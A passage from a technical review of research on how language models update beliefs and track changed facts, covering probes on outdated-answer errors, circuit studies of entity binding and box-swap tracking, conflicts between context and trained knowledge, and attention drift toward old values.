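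Untrained models failed more often when a correction came long after the faulty evidence, which better checking alone doesn't obviously explain. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied agents acting in an environment. It cut the history in failed cases to the two most recent turns, which kept the decisive observation visible, and concluded that distance wasn't the only problem because the agents also had difficulty taking in contradictory evidence.

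Xu and colleagues also asked the model to rank the candidates at each turn. After a correction, an untrained model often left the restored candidate low in its ranking, which suggests that it hadn't re-evaluated the candidates. In other cases it ranked a possible candidate first but then left it off the list, so the failure came between the ranking and the answer.

Finally, they steered the untrained model with the average difference between its activations and those of the trained model, on cases that only the trained model got right. This reduced failures by an average of 46.1% across the two kinds of puzzle. They chose the steering settings on the same Rule Discovery cases they report results for, so the Rule Discovery result is probably optimistic. They used the same settings on Circuit Diagnosis, and failures still fell. As with other steering experiments, this doesn't identify what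 went wrong in the untrained model.

### Telling good reasons from bad ones

A model can change more answers than another and still be worse at revision. In a hypothetical test, two models each receive 100 valid corrections to wrong answers and 100 baseless challenges to right ones. Model A changes its answer after 80 of the corrections and 70 of the challenges, while Model B does so after 50 of the corrections and 5 of the challenges. If every change after a correction leads to the right answer, A ends with 110 right answers out of 200 and B with 145, although A changes its answer almost three times as often.

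This ranking depends on how often users are right. If 90% of the messages were valid corrections, A would end with 75% of its answers right and B with about 55%. A single accuracy figure therefore depends on both the model's judgment and the tester's choice of messages. It is more informative to report separately how often each model accepts valid corrections and how often it accepts baseless challenges. A accepts valid corrections only 10 percentage points more often than baseless challenges, while B accepts them 45 points more often.

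*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports a related trade-off in seven models that had to track a user's changing opinions over many sessions. Models that adapted strongly to the user resisted unsupported drift poorly, while models that stuck more closely to facts missed genuine changes of mind. Making a model generally more or less willing to change would therefore reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

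BeliefTrack's training seems to do more than trade one kind of failure for another, because it reduced all three. A general reluctance to change answers would have made Failed Updates more common, and a general readiness to change them would have made the other two failures more common. However, the test is easier than real conversation in one respect, because it labels the formal evidence and the irrelevant remarks always favour a wrong candidate. A model could do well by ignoring everything outside the formal evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may become less responsive to legitimate feedback, and a remark from a real user may be the only sign that something has changed.

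Outside puzzles, testers often don't know which answer the evidence supports. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a minimum standard they can still apply, which is that on average a model shouldn't back down more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can meet this standard whether it is generally firm or generally deferential. A model that is confidently wrong and refuses a good correction could also meet it, so tests with known answers are still needed.

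Interventions on a model's activations also need to be tested on both valid corrections and incorrect challenges. If steering made a model accept every challenge, the model would score perfectly on valid corrections, and a researcher who tested only those might wrongly conclude that they had found the mechanism for revising beliefs.

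## What probes find when the answer is out of date

When a model repeats an old value, the new value may be missing from the vectors that produce the answer, or it may be present but have less influence on the output than the old one. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers train probes to detect the right answer in the activations of a model that has just given a wrong one.

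### Scoring a probe on the model's errors

Guo and colleagues did this with the 1,200 changed-preference dialogues in CICM:

1. They saved the model's final-layer vector at the point where it was about to answer, together with the preference that was current.
2. They divided the dialogues into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served as the test group, so the probe never trained on a dialogue it was tested on.
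3. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times with the current values shuffled among the dialogues, to see what a probe can achieve by chance.
4. They picked out the dialogues where the model had given an old value and checked how much probability the probe gave to the current one.

The last step matters because a correct answer already shows that the final vector contains the current value in some form.

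On old-value errors, the probe gave the current value a mean probability of 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, close to the earlier 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and far above the 3.2% to 6.4% for shuffled labels. The figures were slightly higher, at about 86%, when the model had wrongly named a value of a different preference. Shuffled labels are a weak baseline because the 21 possible values cover three kinds of preference. A probe that detected only which kind the question was about would score roughly 14% if the values were evenly divided, which is still far below 80%.

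The current value was a little harder to read when the models failed. Adjusted for prompt length, its mean probability was 7.5 percentage points lower on old-value errors than on correct answers in Qwen and 7.3 points lower in Llama. A drop this small can't explain most of the errors, but because these figures are averages, the value could still have been almost absent in a minority of dialogues.

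A much smaller model, Pythia-160M, lost more of the information. On a simpler overwrite task, the probe's probability for the current value was 32 points lower when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues also cut conversations short at several points and asked the question at each. In conversations that ended in an old-value error, the mean probability of the current value fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 by the end. With shuffled labels, it was at most about 0.22. In this model, the new value becomes harder to recover as the conversation continues. The larger models made too few errors in this test to show whether the same happens in them.

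### Similar errors without an update

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-3B using two tasks. In the first, a prompt gives one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", then asks for the first key's value. In the second, the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the earliest. Filler text separates the assignments from the question and repeats a competing word 12 times. The tasks test whether a model can give a wrong answer while its vectors contain the right one, although the errors aren't old-value errors, since the first task has no overwriting and the second asks for an old value.

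The probe chose among about 50 words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Its scores here cover only trials where the model answered with a wrong word from the same set:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe's accuracy on the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the first key | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Value of the first key | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Earliest value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
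| Earliest value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

In the easiest setting, the probe recovered the right word from most of the errors, but only late in the network. At the middle layer, its accuracy was 8%. In the harder settings, it usually failed. The information may have been lost, or the probe may have been too weak to find it, since the probe was trained on only 400 trials, about eight for each word.

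Karim and colleagues use information theory to define how much of the available information reaches the answer. If $V$ is the right value, $H$ the final vector and $Y$ the model's choice, then

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The model computes $Y$ from $H$, so $Y$ can't contain more information about $V$ than $H$ does, and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. A probe also computes its predictions from $H$, so if they contain more information about $V$ than the model's answers do, the answers must omit some of the information about $V$ in $H$.

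They estimate these amounts from error rates. With $M$ equally likely values and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the information is at least

$$\ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is wrong. In the easiest setting, this gives at least 0.45 units for the model's answers and 2.32 for the probe, out of a possible 3.91. These figures illustrate the gap but don't prove its size. The first is only a minimum, and the second comes from errors alone, where the formula's assumption of equally likely values may not hold.

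With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score on the first task from 0 to 399 out of 400. This fix is useful, but it doesn't show that the model still had the information, because the repetition supplies it again.

### When the answer is in the output scores

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on the model's hidden vectors was right 89.8% of the time, even on proofs with a structure it hadn't seen in training. Still, finding the right answer may not require a probe.

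The model answers "yes" when it scores "yes" higher than "no". It did so for every conclusion, valid or invalid, but the difference between the two scores was usually larger for valid ones. If we pick a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the valid one has the larger difference 88.7% of the time. This measure is called AUC, and guessing would give 50%. The scores therefore separated the two groups fairly well, but the model's cutoff for saying "yes" was far too low.

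Villuri and colleagues raised the cutoff from zero to about 2.9. They chose it using 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, which closed more than three quarters of the gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. It moved the average score difference close to zero and mostly preserved the order of the conclusions.

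Moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" helped the larger Qwen3 models little or not at all, because their cutoffs were already well placed. The probe's advantage over the output scores also shrank with size, from 7.6 points of AUC in the smallest model to 0.8 in the 8-billion-parameter model. On a maze task with long paths, the smallest model again answered "yes" every time, but the probe did little better than chance (an AUC of 58%). The model apparently did not represent the right answer there, at least not in a form that a simple classifier could read.

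Part of the probe's success on the proofs came from the wording of the conclusions. With the premises removed, its AUC fell only from 96% to 82%. Without the premises, it is impossible to work out whether a conclusion follows, so the probe must have been using how plausible each conclusion sounded.

A single cutoff couldn't repair old-value errors in the same way, since the right answer differs from one dialogue to the next. Comparing the probe's results with the model's output scores would still be useful, though. If the current value usually has the second-highest score, just below an old one, a probe that finds it adds nothing to what the scores already show. The shuffled labels in the CICM study don't test this. A badly placed cutoff could also explain part of the Belief-R results, where several models kept nearly every conclusion. Their scores for "may or may not" might rise when a new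 premise matters, but not by enough to change the answer.

### Contradictions in stories

A reader who meets a contradiction in a story has to notice it and still take it into account at the end. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human reading. In both versions of one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger, but one version first describes her as a strict vegetarian, while the other says she never worries about her diet.

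They trained probes to tell the incoherent stories from the coherent ones, using the model's vectors either at the end of the critical sentence or at the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7:

| | Probe accuracy at the critical sentence | Probe accuracy at the story's end | Mean rating, coherent stories | Mean rating, incoherent stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
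| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

In every model, the contradiction was easier to detect at the critical sentence than at the end. With only 50 stories, the four smaller models' scores at the end may be little better than chance. Most models also rated the incoherent and coherent stories similarly. The last two models write out their reasoning before answering, but this didn't reliably help. Qwen3-8B sometimes found contradictions in harmless details, such as a character exercising before and after his walks.

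These results complicate the claim that a model always keeps the information it needs. In a transformer, later text can't change the vectors at the cheeseburger sentence, so the signal remains there, but the model may not carry it forward to later positions. The model could still read the signal through attention, as de Langis and colleagues point out, but only if a head retrieves it when the rating question arrives. In CICM, by contrast, the probe reads the vector after the question, which could already have led attention heads to retrieve the current value. Probing the model just before it gives its rating would make the two studies easier to compare.

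Probe accuracy at the end of the story also doesn't explain the ratings very well. It was the same for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but Llama's ratings differed by 1.86 points between the two kinds of story and Qwen's by 0.68.

The probes may have been detecting unlikely sentences rather than contradictions, since the models also assigned lower probabilities to the incoherent sentences. To test this, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, in which an explanation removes the contradiction. In Mary's story, her friend Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. Someone who followed the explanation would find the cheeseburger unexpected but not contradictory.

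The probes distinguished these corrected stories from the incoherent ones with an accuracy of only 41% to 64%, even at the best layer for each model. They were no better at distinguishing them from the ordinary coherent stories (43% to 54%). The models therefore didn't clearly represent the corrected stories as either coherent or incoherent, and the results don't show whether they had taken in the correction. A study of revision would need many more corrected stories, because they test whether a correction changes how a model represents a later event.

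### Predicting when a model takes back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, in which a model acknowledges, unprompted, that an answer it just gave was wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers of this kind and let the models continue writing after them. The three models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions. The answers they retracted were usually wrong.

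Yang and Jia trained a probe to measure what they call the model's belief, using 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, half of them right and half wrong. The probe uses the vector just after an answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. Its training data included no examples of retraction.

On the new questions, the probe predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. The models tended to retract answers with low scores and keep answers with high ones, whether or not those answers were right. In many of the failures, then, the probe gave the wrong answer a high score. In the CICM result, by contrast, the probe identified the right answer while the model gave another. The model had learned Clinton's birthplace in training, but that fact had little effect on the vector the probe read.

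Yang and Jia then tested whether the signal affects what the model does. They took the average difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers in the training data, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "correct" reduced retractions to almost zero. They applied the same change to right and wrong answers, so the result shows that the direction can control how readily a model retracts, but not that it helps the model judge when to retract.

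Steering worked partly by making the model write more. On the questions about people's birthplaces and professions, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after its answer 74% of the time without steering. Steering towards "wrong" reduced this to 0.2%, and the model often went on to state a relevant fact, such as the person's birthplace. Steering also increased the model's attention to its answer. When the researchers trained the model to retract wrong answers, the probe's scores matched the truth more closely and the model retracted more accurately.

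These experiments concern conflicts with trained knowledge rather than with new information in the context. Applying the same probe just after the model gives an outdated answer would show whether it represents that answer as correct.

### Why a readable signal may not affect the answer

A model's vectors contain a lot of information about the text, so a probe trained to find one detail may succeed even if no later component uses that detail.

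In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of arithmetic problems and let models continue from there. A probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUC above 98% in all five models and settings they tested. But when used to predict which altered problems the model would get wrong because of the error, the probe did about as well as guessing, with an AUC between 47% and 53%.

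The models' stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers either. When asked for a confidence score, they almost always gave one of the two extremes, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Turning on Qwen3-4B's written reasoning barely changed what the probe could detect, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 1.2% on the altered problems and from 29.1% to 12.8% on the unaltered ones.

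The probe's failure to predict wrong answers is limited evidence. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so there were few correct answers for the error to change. The probe also may not have been detecting that the arithmetic was wrong. Most of its success appeared after a single layer, which is enough for attention to collect the digits of an earlier result but seems too little to check the calculation. It may instead have learned what the altered numbers tend to look like. However, it still worked on types of error missing from its training data, with an AUC above 91% in every case.

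Visible features of the text can also explain a probe's success. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than probes on the hidden vectors. A useful probe therefore has to outperform baselines that use the visible text, the model's output scores, or shuffled labels.

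In CICM, the attention mechanism could leave information about the current value that a probe can read, even when the model answers with an old one. A head that gives 48% of its attention to the current value and 52% to old ones, as in the example of Ana's key, adds some information about each to the residual stream. A probe could recover the current value from this mixture, although the old values have more influence on the answer. The model would then be using the current value but giving it too little weight. Alternatively, the current value may be in a part of the vector that has almost no effect on the output. The probe's score would look the same in both cases.

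To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the signal. They could remove the probe's direction in dialogues that the model gets right. If this makes the model give old values, and removing a random direction doesn't, the model was probably relying on that signal. Steering towards the current value in dialogues that the model gets wrong is a weaker test.

The steering experiment by Guo and colleagues was of this weaker kind. Steering at the final layer reduced the share of answers that kept their original type of error by more than an equally large random change did. The difference was 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama, but less than two points in both models when the steering was near the middle of the network. The answer can therefore still change late in the computation, but steering so close to the output may only make the right word more likely.

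The same objection applies to sparse autoencoder features, which are also read from a model's activations. Activation patching is a better way to find out where in the model the old value gains its advantage over the new one.

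## Circuit studies of changed facts and conflicting sources

A model can carry the current value in its vectors and still answer with an old one. Knowing how a model works out the current value when it answers correctly helps explain this error. Researchers have studied this process with short texts about boxes. Suppose Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says that someone swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what is in R.

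The model could reach "sock" in two ways. It could update its representation of the boxes when it reads about the swap, so that the vectors from that point on represent the sock in R and the rabbit in S. It would then only need to look up R to answer the question. Or it could keep the original pairs, store the fact that R and S were swapped, and work out what R contains only when it reaches the question.

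### How a model connects a box with its contents

Either way, the model has to represent which item goes with which box. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it in nine open models using texts in which nothing changes, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." They found that models combine three signals to answer a question like "What does Tim love?":

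- **Position:** Tim's pair is the fourth in the list.
- **Name:** the answer is the item stored together with "Tim". The paper calls this the lexical mechanism.
- **Pointer:** an earlier step has already found "tea" and passes on a reference to that word. The paper calls this the reflexive mechanism.

The pointer matters most when the answer comes earlier in the text than the word mentioned in the question. If someone asks who loves tea, the model can't find "tea" stored at "Tim", because it computed the vector at "Tim" before it read "tea".

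To separate the signals, the researchers ran the model on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the vector at the last token into the run on the original text. This vector carried the position "second", the name "Ann" and a pointer to "pie". In the original text, the position leads to jam, the name to ale and the pointer to pie, so the model's answer showed which signal had the most influence.

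With 20 groups of items, position alone determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others landed on neighbouring groups. The name or the pointer did more of the work there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

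Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by the position, name and pointer signals. The position term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups, and its width depends on where in the list it is centred. Each of the other two terms raises the score of only one group. In Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

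Each name and item in these texts belongs to only one group. But when Ana moves her key from the tin to the drawer, both places are linked to the same key, so the model can't use the name to tell them apart. It would have to rely more on other signals, such as position, which doesn't clearly separate neighbours in the middle of a list. That might be why Qwen2.5-7B's errors on the simple overwrite task favoured the most recent old value, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't test overwritten values.

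### Putting objects in and taking them out

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on texts about seven boxes whose contents change. Each text describes the boxes and then how objects are added, removed or moved. It ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model completes.

To test whether the model represents the contents of all the boxes, they trained probes on its vector at the final "the". One set of probes predicted which box held each object. In CodeLlama-13B, their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named at the end, and its accuracy reached almost 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

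Further probes tested each sentence that described a change, since a model might store the boxes' contents somewhere other than the last vector. These probes had to list the current contents of the box in that sentence. In CodeLlama-13B, they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they listed were correct. At the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%. The model seems to combine the information about a box's contents mainly after the prompt names the box it has to describe.

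Tang and colleagues found that probes could read the box's earlier and final contents around the same layers, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel at that point. If it applied the changes one by one, with each layer using the previous layer's result, the earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents.

However, these models did poorly at the task in the set-up used for the probes. CodeLlama gave a complete and correct list for only 13% of non-empty boxes after one change, and Llama-3.1-70B did so for 29% of all boxes. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached 91%. A model that seldom works out the contents of one box may have no complete representation of all the boxes for a probe to find, so the result might not hold for a model that does the task well. The test of earlier layers is more convincing here because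 it used only texts that the model completed correctly.

### Finding an added object

Tang and colleagues next traced how CodeLlama finds an object that someone adds. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and found four groups of attention heads. Suppose the rabbit is in Box R and someone puts a watch there too. The model finds the watch as follows:

1. At "Box R" in the sentence about the watch, heads record where the watch comes in the order of objects.
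2. At "Box R" in the final phrase, heads look back to that earlier mention and collect this information.
3. At the final "the", heads read it from "Box R" in the final phrase.
4. Later heads at the same word use it to find "watch" in the text and raise its score.

The rabbit's score rises through a similar chain that starts from the opening description. The two chains use mostly different heads for the first two steps but share many heads for the last two. In this test, both objects belong in the answer, but CodeLlama usually listed only the original contents or only the added ones. It got the first object right 91% of the time and the whole list 19% of the time.

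### Removal as a label on the object

Removal is harder to trace because a correct answer leaves the removed object out. Tang and colleagues therefore compared each object's score with and without the removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell behind the others. The effect was weaker but still present when the object was removed from a different box than the one named in the final phrase.

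They then looked for a label marking an object as removed. Probes could detect one in the removal sentence, at both the object's name and the box's number. Erasing it at the name made CodeLlama list the object again, but erasing it at the number didn't. So after "Remove the sock from Box S", the model seems to mark the sock as removed without linking the removal to Box S. The label later suppresses "sock" as an answer for every box.

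In the usual version of the test, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where it should fail. The table gives versions of these situations with the sock, how often each model left the sock out, and how often erasing the label brought it back.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Brought back, CodeLlama | Brought back, Llama |
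|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes S and T each have a sock. Remove the one in S. What is in T? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The sock is in T. Remove the sock from S. What is in T? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Remove the sock from S, then put it in R. What is in R? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The middle row is the weakest evidence because the instruction is impossible to carry out. A reader might reasonably think the speaker named the wrong box and meant the sock in T. CodeLlama also leaves objects out of its lists when nobody has removed anything, so the omissions alone aren't enough to show that the label had an effect. The recoveries are better evidence, although each percentage is from the layer that worked best.

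Erasing the label helped CodeLlama least when the sock went back into a box, where the model must also track the order of the two instructions. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got this right, so it can't rely only on a label that ignores order. Tang and colleagues also didn't find the full path from the label to the answer. Still, their results show that a model can pass a test of changed facts by using a shortcut, then fail when a fact changes back, as when Ana returns the key to the tin.

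### Following a swap

Marking an object as gone doesn't help with a swap, since both objects are still there. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps in two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They assume that each box shares an abstract label, or binding ID, with its original contents. For example, Box R and the rabbit have label 0, and Box S and the sock have label 1. On their account, swapping the contents doesn't change these labels. Instead, when asked about Box R, the model replaces label 0 with label 1 and retrieves the item with label 1, the sock.

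Patching supported this account. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, where the model answers, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. If the model had updated its representation of the boxes after the swap, information about the sock should have passed through the updated representation of Box R.

Oh and Demberg also copied in activations from a run on a different arrangement of the boxes. Copying them in at the full stop after the swap sentence had a limited effect, concentrated on the box in the original question. Copying them in at the colon after "Answer" had a stronger and more consistent effect across all three boxes. The model therefore has some information about the swap before the question, but apparently not a complete new arrangement.

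They then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-2-9B, they kept 38 of the 672 heads and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model still chose the right item 89% of the time, compared with 100% when intact and 34% with random sets of heads of the same size. With three items to choose from, 34% is about what guessing would give. On the example with the rabbit and the sock, the heads work roughly like this:

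1. Some heads pick up from the swap sentence that R has traded places with S.
2. Others use this to turn the question's reference to R into a reference to S's original label.
3. Heads at the colon use that label to decide where to read.
4. The last heads read "sock" from the opening description and raise its score.

To check the third step, Oh and Demberg copied only the attention pattern of those heads from a prompt in which the answer was in the other position. This raised the score of "rabbit", the item at that position in the original prompt, by 6.79. When they copied the pattern from a prompt with different objects in the same positions, the new object's score rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore seem to control which position the model reads from, rather than carrying the object.

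Finally, they tested whether these heads find their target by matching a label in the query with labels in the keys. They averaged the queries for each label and added the difference to the query at the colon:

$$q \leftarrow q + \bar{q}_1 - \bar{q}_0$$

If queries carry labels, this shift should change a query for label 0 into a query for label 1. In Gemma-2-9B, such shifts changed which label received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. Shifting the corresponding keys as well reduced the figure to 12%, as expected if queries and keys have to match.

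The evidence for label matching is much weaker in the other models. In Gemma-3-12B, shifting the query changed the most-attended label in only 4% of cases, less often than a random change did. In the Llama models, shifting the keys had a clear effect but shifting the query had little, and shifting both didn't cancel the effect. All four models may work out the swap late, but only one shows clear signs of doing so by matching labels in queries and keys.

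### Why old statements can still compete

In both studies, models mostly leave the original statements as they are and work out the current state when they reach the question. The studies differ on how much the box matters. CodeLlama's label for a removed object depends little on the box, but a model has to keep track of which boxes traded places to follow a swap.

The two studies also seem to disagree about order. Tang and colleagues found that models combine changes in parallel, while Oh and Demberg describe a chain of steps. Both findings could be right, because in the chain the model determines which label it needs before it retrieves any object, so a probe for the box's earlier contents might find nothing at the intermediate steps. A better test would swap the contents of the same box twice, so that the model has to follow the label through both swaps. Oh and Demberg added a second swap,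 but only as a distractor.

When the model works out the state this late, outdated statements can still affect its answer. The sentence that puts the rabbit in Box R is unchanged, so only the redirected query keeps the model from reading it. If the redirection is too weak, some attention goes to the rabbit, and the model may answer with it. A model that had written out the new arrangement could read the answer from there without repeating the update, although the old sentence would still be available.

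Each new update adds another old value that the model must rule out. A line such as `locker = 9036` also includes nothing to show that the previous number no longer applies, so it may not create anything like the removal label. This reasoning fits the old-value errors in overwrite tasks, but it is extrapolated from box experiments that used different models and usually involved only one change. Testing it requires measuring and changing a model's attention to old values when it makes such an error.

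### Memory heads and context heads

The competing answer can also come from trained knowledge. If a prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, the model can answer "Rome" from the context or "Paris" from training. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like this in the older models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. By blocking attention between parts of the prompt, they found that the last token first receives information about the question. In later layers, some attention heads at that token, which they called memory heads, contribute the answer from training, and others, called context heads, copy the answer from the context.

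They tested whether they could use this division to control the answer by switching off heads. On average across eight models, switching off heads that worked against the trained answer raised its share from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off heads that worked against the context's answer raised its share from 50.3% to 88.8%. They chose the heads using questions about capitals, and the effect on other subjects was often smaller. In GPT-2 XL, the share of trained answers rose from 59% to 98% for questions about capitals, but only from 37% to 51% for questions about countries.

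When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but blocking attention suggested that it now copied this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. An answer that agrees with training therefore doesn't have to come from the heads that retrieve trained knowledge.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the prompt. They first gave Gemma-2b prompts containing one false sentence and ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer. Removing any one of the top four raised it by 0.11 to 0.18. They then replaced the sentence with a coherent passage supporting the same false answer. Two of the four heads now had the opposite effect. Removing them individually lowered the false answer's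 probability by 0.13 and 0.17 and made the answer learned in training more likely.

The paper calls all four heads "context heads", which is confusing, since removing a head that copies from the context should make the context's answer less likely. Whatever the heads are called, the same head can favour one source with a short statement and the other with a longer passage, so a map of heads made with one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

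Changes that help separately can also work against each other when combined. With the coherent passages, the trained answer initially had a probability of 0.03. Changing the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. The same problem could affect attempts to steer this choice with sparse autoencoder features.

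### What decides between context and trained knowledge

Whether a model gives the answer it learned in training or the one in the prompt depends on the model, the fact and the wording. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller compared answers from 31 open models. Larger models tended to give the answer from training more often (rank correlation 0.53), partly because small models know less. For instance, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt.

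In 17 of the 31 models, trained answers were also more common for countries that appear more often in text. Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no such pattern. Training after the initial stage reduced the share of trained answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 models, but increased it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

The wording had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B's share of trained answers differed by 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt asked for the capital in a question or had the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course". A coherent passage supporting the false answer made all 31 models more likely to give it. Unrelated text had less consistent effects. Adding about 128 tokens on plant biology between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the context from 29% to 93%, but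 some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models followed it less. If a few words can change the answer this much, researchers need to test attention heads on several wordings before concluding that they cause a model's preference.

Models may also be less likely to accept a new claim if they have already given a different answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five commercial and open models 450 factual questions, adding a false sentence such as one naming the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when it came with the question, but 84% of the time when the model had already answered in a previous turn. The latter rate was lower for well-known facts (71%) than for obscure ones (95%). DeepSeek V3 followed the sentence only 53% of the time after answering, but in about a quarter of cases it hedged or gave neither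 answer.

This looks like resistance to revising an earlier answer, but only the second version introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the models more suspicious. A fairer comparison would use the same introduction in both. The models also knew only 40% to 62% of the answers without help, so following the false sentence didn't always mean giving up something they knew.

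Instructions had the largest effect in the study. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still visible, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. Jeripity Venkata measured only the models' answers, so these results don't show whether the instruction changes what the attention heads retrieve or only which retrieved answer the model gives.

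## Causal tests of attention to old information

If a model works out the current state only when it reaches the question, as the box experiments suggest, old-value errors could occur because attention heads read too much from the old statements. Guo and colleagues propose this explanation and call the pattern attention drift. On their account, an error develops as follows:

1. Every assignment of the variable stays in the context, with its own key and value vectors.
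2. At the answer position, some heads match the question to old assignments as strongly as to the current one, or more strongly.
3. The heads copy what they read, so the old values together can add more to the residual stream than the current value does.
4. An old value gets the highest output score, even though a probe can still recover the current value.

The tests require access to a model's activations, so they used open models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Different models support different parts of the account:

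| Claim | Evidence from |
|---|---|
| The current value is still readable on old-value errors | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-160M |
| Attention favours old values more when the answer is wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, but not clearly Llama-3.1-8B |
| Conflicting updates shift attention towards old values | Five models, even when they answer correctly |
| Replacing or removing particular components changes the answer | Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-160M |
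| Redirecting attention corrects many errors | Six models, but not Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-1.5B |

### Attention when the answer is wrong

To measure attention drift, Guo and colleagues add up a head's attention from the answer position to the old assignments, $A_{\text{old}}$, and to the current one, $A_{\text{current}}$. The old-value share is

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

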